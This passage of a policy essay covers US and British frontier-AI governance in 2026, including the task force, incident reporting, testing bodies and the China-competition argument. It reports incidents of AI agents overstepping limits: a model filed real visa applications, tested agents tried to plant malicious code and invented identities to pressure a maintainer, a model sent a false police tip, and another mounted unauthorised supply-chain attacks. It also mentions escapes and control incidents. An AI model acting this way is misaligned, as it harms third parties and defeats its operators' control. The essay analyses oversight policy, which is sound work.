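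- Michael designs a system through which developers can warn officials early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.
- The president's science advisers write a report on AI risk.

The White House says nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules. The Force has since agreed the Accord's first deadlines with the six companies, which shows it can get commitments from developers that want to cooperate.

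Some of the Force's members also have legal powers in their other jobs. The FTC can order a company to file a special report on its practices even if nobody suspects it of breaking the law. In 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. But Congress gave the power to issue these orders to the commission, not the Force.

The Force may have replaced the ten-person board that Trump suggested on the day of the Accord, or he may still create that board.

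Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expected Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he suggested that the Force would probably offer the organisation voluntary guidance and consider whether it needed legal backing. He warned that nobody would trust the companies if they both defined safety and chose who judged it. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and was overseen by Clayton when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Сизов reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar body in July.

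FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. An AI organisation without a similar law would be closer to the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme.

### A request to report accidents

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications. The Force's leaders then told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately and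 that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". No statute lets the Force impose this duty, but a developer that sells to the government may comply anyway because the consequences of refusing are unclear.

NIST, NSA and CISA followed with more detailed advice on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including limiting agents' access to networks, preserving evidence, strengthening containment before restarting a test, and notifying the government. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define near misses and, according to Hoefer, offer channels for reporting them.

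This federal definition is broader than the one in California's SB 53. State officials thought that even the attack on Hugging Face did not require a report under SB 53's definition. The federal definition would probably have covered the escapes that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026, so it is better for catching early warnings, but companies are free to ignore it.

A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A statute that started the reporting deadline at detection would have the same weakness unless it also required companies to monitor their agents.

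Getting companies to report frankly is harder because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. American aviation has handled this problem well. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The scheme is voluntary and has received around two million reports, but it works partly because the regulator has a penalty to waive. Michael can offer a developer little comparable leniency, and he cannot protect it from a private lawsuit.

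### Science advisers with companies to run

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will report to the Force on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Particle.news' *Trump Names 13 Tech Leaders to PCAST to Advise on AI* lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Lisa Su of AMD among the council's first members. Sacks and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, co-chair the council.

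Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the Accord, so they will advise the president on how to hold their own companies accountable. Meta, Google and Huang also helped pay for Trump's White House ballroom. Earlier presidents appointed technology executives too, and Barack Obama's council included Google's Eric Schmidt. Such executives have useful knowledge, particularly of cybersecurity. But a finding by this group that developers need no new duties would be hard to trust, even if it were correct. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to have a fairly balanced membership, though courts have rarely enforced that requirement.

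Officials could reduce some conflicts of interest without going to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres do not depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities for classified work. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

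### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government's main civilian experts on frontier models work at a small centre inside NIST. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 gave it a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI, that includes "Super Intelligence".

CAISI has had more access to AI models than its size would suggest. By 5 May 2026 it had completed over 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

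NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". In one example, which OpenAI reported in September 2025, the centre found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Testing by agreement works best in cases like this, where the flaws were clear, the repair was quick, and OpenAI had no reason to keep them.

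The centre's position has since weakened. Collin Burns became its director in April 2026 but lasted less than a week, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic while the administration was fighting the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Sizov noted that the centre did not play a central role in that summer's main events. The Commerce Department used an export directive to force Anthropic's models off the market in June, and the White House left the centre off the list of agencies in a new programme for coordinating work on software flaws.

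In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre still had no permanent director. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

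The centre still works on general guidance. Its staff helped write the October practices, and on 24 November they asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon. But the centre cannot use general guidance to warn the public about a particular model. A body that cannot order a company to act relies heavily on publicity, which the centre has largely given up.

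Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but staff would still need a legal power to demand access to a model if its developer refused to let them test it.

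### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has gone furthest with testing by agreement. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is part of the science and technology department and has no statute of its own. Its annual budget is about eight times that of the American centre, according to Associated Press figures.

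Developers give the institute models that the public cannot use. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the institute published tests of a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks. The model completed an attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and on the other, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a single success shows that a model can do a task, which is often what officials most need to know.

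The institute has also been open about its own mistakes. In August, about a week after routine cyber tests, it disclosed that agents in the tests had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that neither company sold. On 1 October AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. A government tester can cause the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent, so it needs rules of its own.

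On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI later decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but there is no public evidence that AISI's result was the reason.

The institute's influence on safeguards is clearer than its influence on releases. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to repairs. No developer appears to have announced in 2026 that it delayed or cancelled a release because of the institute's findings. A company might do so privately, so the institute's influence could be greater, but outsiders cannot measure it.

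The institute cannot require a developer to submit a model, hand over records or wait for its results. In 2025 TIME reported that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release in March. Although Google had signed the Seoul commitments, it still decided when the institute could begin its work. Testers who depend on companies for access also have some reason to avoid upsetting them, although the institute's publications on Mythos and Astra suggest that this has not silenced it.

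### Britain's delayed bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill when a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law in September 2026. That month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

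On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. They warned that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They added that no reliable evidence suggested current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

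Few advisory bodies get a prime minister's attention so quickly. Prime Minister Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that he plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, and that his government also plans cybersecurity legislation. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

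The experts' warning that voluntary methods may not be enough has so far led to a proposal for another agreement. Parliament could require any company that offers a frontier model in Britain to let the institute test it, and it would not need the rest of the G20 to agree. An international compact would not give the institute that power, because under British law even a binding treaty generally needs an act of Parliament before it can impose duties on companies. There is still a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement first, since most frontier developers are based abroad and would find a common standard easier to follow.

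### Why the transportation board's powers matter

People who think an advisory body can be effective through expertise and publicity alone often point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It cannot ground an aircraft, write a safety rule or fine an airline. Even so, it has long reported that companies and regulators adopt more than 80% of its recommendations.

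But Congress gave the board's investigators powers that no AI advisory body has. They can enter an accident site, examine and test wreckage, copy records and require witnesses to testify. If a company refuses, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Manufacturers' engineers usually help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. METR's researchers were in a much weaker position when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, since they and OpenAI had to agree on the questions in advance.

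The statute also makes it safer to be frank, because nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, although the underlying facts can still come out in court. When the board sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. AI companies have no such duty to answer the president's science advisers.

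The 80% figure does not prove that recommendations work without regulation. Many of the board's recommendations go to agencies that can make them compulsory, and an airline that ignores the rest knows that a rule may follow. The board may also avoid recommending things nobody would accept. Its expensive proposals have met more resistance. In about 1970, it began calling for systems that automatically stop a train before a collision. Railways did little until Congress required the technology in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. They finished installing it in 2020, at a cost of more than $10 billion.

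Mark Warner's blocked bill would have created an AI Safety Board. Congress could also copy the NTSB more closely by giving a small agency the power to investigate AI accidents but not to license models. This might appeal to people who fear a federal licensing office, because developers would still make their own release decisions.

### Boards that disappeared in January 2025

The best American evidence that expertise and publicity can influence companies without legal powers comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2022 under an order from President Biden. The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a severe report on how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email systems. It found the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. After repeated questions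 from the board, Microsoft corrected a public explanation of the attack that it had known for months to be inaccurate. The company's president later accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

An advisory board can therefore change how a very large company behaves. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, since it sells a lot of software to the government and the hackers had read officials' email. The Biden administration still thought the board needed limited subpoena power and asked Congress for it in 2023, but Congress did not grant it.

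On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. Its Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. The board had completed three reviews in about three years.

The same decision ended the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board after less than nine months, even though its members included industry leaders such as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sundar Pichai, along with civil rights leaders and academics. The board had helped produce one main document, a voluntary framework for using AI in critical infrastructure.

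A body that a government can abolish at will may still survive. Britain's institute has lasted longer without a statute and has survived a change of governing party, helped by support from both main parties. A statute gives only partial protection. The law allows a president to remove NTSB members only for causes such as neglect of duty, but Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. The board's investigators kept their subpoena powers, which only Congress can take away.

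## Competition with China as a reason for light rules

The argument about China has affected federal AI policy more visibly than any other argument for light rules. In May 2026 Trump cited it when he refused to sign an order that was already voluntary. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lead over China in frontier AI matters for American security.
2. Binding rules would slow American developers and shrink that lead.
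3. China would not slow down in return.
4. The United States should therefore keep its rules light.

David Sacks is probably the most influential advocate of the argument that competition with China justifies light rules. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described him as believing that regulation would make the United States lose a potentially existential race. Trump similarly opened the June 2026 order by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

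Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on the size of the effects. A rule may well be worth having if it shortens a six-month American lead by a week, but probably not if it shortens the lead by five months.

### How the argument changed the June order

Officials spent weeks negotiating the order and briefed the leading companies on it. The text leaked before the planned signing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as about as mild as a serious response to frontier AI could be. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release, and the leaked text already included the clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

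On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, with some executives already on their way. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Associated Press (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) gave the same reason.

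Other reasons may have mattered too. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop frontier models, had also lobbied against the order. According to Kahn, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. These worries about government power would apply even if China had no AI industry. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also reported that several chief executives could not attend the signing.

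AI companies disagreed about the draft. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while some others wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder. Trump's political base was not united behind Sacks either. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked the president that week to make testing compulsory.

The order came back within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that the matter could not be put off forever because models were getting more powerful. Trump approved the new version on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day. Aides had cut the window from 90 days to 30 but made few other substantive changes.

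Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). If he is right, a statute requiring the same 30 days of access need not cause much delay either. A voluntary framework does have one speed advantage, since a company that is running late can skip the review, but that is also when an outside check might be most useful.

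### How far ahead American models are

Estimates of the American lead range from about two months to eight, depending on the models, the skills and the tests.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the lag was 93 days. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the lag on that date was 52 days.

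Other tests put Chinese developers further behind. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used 16 benchmarks and estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so developers would find it harder to raise their scores by training for them.

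The gap also seems larger in hacking, the skill the June order covers. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for an earlier version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for older open-weight models.

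| Source | Chinese model | Skills | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 to 2025 | The best at each time | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days, or about 3 months |

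These figures compare models that the public can use. Companies in both countries have unreleased models that may be stronger, so the true gap in capability could be wider or narrower.

Reading a trend from the table is risky because the methods differ. Raschka's own series is more consistent. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. DeepSeek happened to release R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, so by this measure China's lag halved during a period with almost no binding federal safety rules for frontier models. Light rules may have slowed this decline, but they did not stop it.

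### What the lead is worth

The first premise is reasonable, at least for hacking. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. When American developers are six months ahead, defenders have about six months to find and fix such flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them.

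The time provided by a lead over China is useful only if somebody spends it on repairs, which is why trusted partners get early access. Delaying general release shortens the lead, but it also puts the lead to use by allowing time for those repairs.

Neither tougher nor looser safety rules would do much about the price competition that could erode America's commercial lead in AI. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that a model near the frontier could win customers because it cost 40% less and could run on their own computers. Axios also described a dilemma for the administration, since tougher rules could slow American companies while China accelerated, and looser ones could let dangerous capabilities out.

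### How much of the lead a review would use up

The second premise can be tested by subtracting the length of a review from the American lead. The table shows how much of the lead would remain if the review delayed every American release by its full length and Chinese companies carried on as before.

| Length of review | Out of 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro in December) | Out of 64 days (the same model at its release) | Out of 183 days (about 6 months, for hacking) |
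|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days, in Warner's July bill | 72 | 43 | 162 |
| 30 days, the maximum in the June order | 63 | 34 | 153 |
| 45 days, in Warner's blocked bill | 48 | 19 | 138 |
| 90 days, the maximum in the May draft | 3 | China ahead by 26 | 93 |

Sacks's objection to the 90-day window was fair, since a company that used all of it could have lost nearly all of its public lead over Moonshot. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, also accepted that the delay would be a real drawback. They cited a practical concern from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had counted six model releases within three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day window, but only two with a 30-day window.

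A 30-day review would use up at most about a third of the 93 days, and the actual loss would probably be smaller. The company can run its own final tests and keep training its next model during the same month. The NSA has the new model from the first day of the review, so the review doesn't delay the government's own access. And if Chinese developers learn partly from the answers of released American models, they have to wait for the release too.

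A 30-day delay to every release also shrinks the lead by 30 days only once, whereas the loss from a rule that slows development itself accumulates. Slowing American research by 5% would set it back about 18 days a year, or 91 days over five years, which is nearly the whole lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. People who worry about China should therefore worry more about limits on training or on a company's use of its own models than about a month of testing before release. The August framework, which reportedly restricts employees' access during a review, could reduce the lead more than a statute that only required access for testers.

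### Compliance costs and larger advantages

There are few good measurements of the financial cost of frontier AI laws, partly because California's law took effect only in January 2026. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission expected compliance for a high-risk AI system worth €170,000 to cost €6,000 to €7,000. Outside verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5 to 9% of the system's value. The forecast covered products such as recruitment software, and a frontier developer could spread its fixed costs over a much larger budget.

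As a rough upper estimate, suppose ten American developers each spent $100 million a year on compliance, enough to employ several hundred well-paid staff. The total of $1 billion would equal about 0.35% of private investment in American AI in 2025. That investment was $285.9 billion, 23 times the Chinese figure, according to Caixin Global (2026).

American developers also have far more computing power. Bogaart and colleagues reported that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Safety reports and audits are unlikely to decide who leads when the advantage is this large.

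### China's own binding rules

The third premise is only partly true, because China has regulated AI with binding rules for longer than the United States. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

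A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, tells companies how to test a model before they register it:

- Its answers must be acceptable for at least 90% of a sample of test questions.
- It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions.

The June order has no pass mark of any kind, and Trump ruled out the type of approval that Chinese developers need at home.

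However, these rules do not show that China would slow its research. They deal mostly with issues such as political content, discrimination and privacy, and much less with hacking or biological weapons. The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train as powerful a model as it likes, and government approval mainly affects when the public there can use it.

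That may change. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网. Such standards could cover training, which the present rules largely leave alone. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. But the agency's plan is not yet law, and China's cabinet dropped a draft AI law from its legislative plan for 2025 after listing it in the plans for 2023 and 2024.

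### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines how competition affects safety. The earlier example showed why two companies with equally good AI models might both release early. In the race this paper describes, one team can be ahead, and the teams can care a lot or a little about who wins.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values a disaster at 0, winning safely at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

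Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the rival.
2. If the rival stays behind, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*).
3. The rival stays behind as long as *s* − *Δ* is no more than *s* × (1 − *e*), which means that *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*.
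4. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ*/*e* is 1 or more.

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| | Enmity of 0.3 | Enmity of 0.6 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.1** | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| **Lead of 0.3** | 0% | 50% | 70% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the leading team is less careful when its lead is smaller or the enmity between teams is greater. They also found that extra teams can add to the danger. Information about rivals' progress can add to it too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

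The model is the best theoretical support for Sacks's side, because in it one country's restraint can make disaster more likely. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5. If an American law required the leader to choose 0.7, a Chinese rival could win by choosing just under 0.4. The rival would value winning this way at nearly 0.4 and staying behind at 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so it would overtake. The chance of disaster would then rise from 50% to just over 60%, and the United States would also have lost the race.

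With the same numbers, a law would help if an agreement between the two countries reduced enmity to 0.4. The leader could then go up to a safety level of 0.75 before the rival had a reason to overtake, so the law would do no harm. If both teams had to choose at least 0.7, the leader would win with a 30% chance of disaster.

A third case may be closer to the present situation. Suppose two American companies are 0.05 apart, the Chinese developer is 0.3 behind the leader, and enmity is 0.6 throughout. Fear of its American rival would push the leader's safety level down to about 0.05 ÷ 0.6 = 0.08. A law that bound both American companies could raise it to 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 before the Chinese developer gained anything by overtaking. American developers do seem to be very close. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index (Mantell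 and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A statute could therefore use the lead over China to reduce the competitive pressure between American companies, which none of them can do alone.

The model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every precaution slows development, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. In practice, developers overtake each other every few months. If being first brings only a temporary advantage, they have less reason to cut corners than the model predicts. Also, no one knows how to convert a lead of 93 days into a value of *Δ*, so the model is useful for predicting the direction of an effect but not for setting the length of a review.

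### Theft, copying and chips

A country can also lose its lead because a rival steals or copies its models. Axios reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. If the accusations are true, part of the narrowing of the American lead is unrelated to how fast American companies are allowed to work.

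Theft of a model's weights would be worse, since the thief would have the whole model. Some safety rules would therefore protect the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 93 days ahead and faces a 30% chance of a theft that wipes out its lead. Its expected lead is 0.7 × 93 ≈ 65 days. A security rule that delayed the developer by 10 days but halved the chance of theft would raise its expected lead to 0.85 × 83 ≈ 71 days. Companies have some reason to secure their weights anyway, but they showed less evidence of progress on this than on any other White House commitment. The country as a whole would also share the loss from a theft.

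The United States already uses binding law to keep its lead. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. According to Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended this requirement to chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to those chips entirely. A six-month delay would help the American lead far more than a 30-day review could hurt it.

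Supporters of light rules can correctly answer that there is no inconsistency here, because chip controls slow China and safety rules slow the United States. But the comparison weakens the claim that the U.S. lead depends on leaving American developers alone, because the government could pair a modest safety law with stricter chip controls and still stay ahead. However, Axios reports that Chinese companies have evaded the controls by obtaining restricted Nvidia chips through large smuggling networks.

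### What Trump and Xi agreed

The worry about one-sided restraint would be much weaker if China accepted similar limits. The two governments discussed AI twice in autumn 2026, with modest results.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would go further than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision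 to use nuclear weapons. But Voice of America did not find the new agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks.

On the public record, the United States and China have a way to warn each other about accidents but no shared limit on training, testing or release, and neither has agreed to let the other check anything. An American law that imposed a long pause would still depend on China's goodwill, so the competition argument for light rules holds against such a law. The argument is weak against duties that would slow developers only a little, such as reporting accidents or securing model weights.

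American rules may also make an agreement with China easier to reach. According to WIRED, Bessent's plan to explore a joint framework with China was on hold until Trump had settled his own policy, and the June order allowed Bessent to begin. However, American companies can decline to take part under that order, so if China promised to have its developers' models tested before release, the United States could promise in return only to invite American developers to do the same. Congress could give negotiators more to offer by passing a law with modest duties that would become stricter once China had adopted comparable ones and both sides could verify them.
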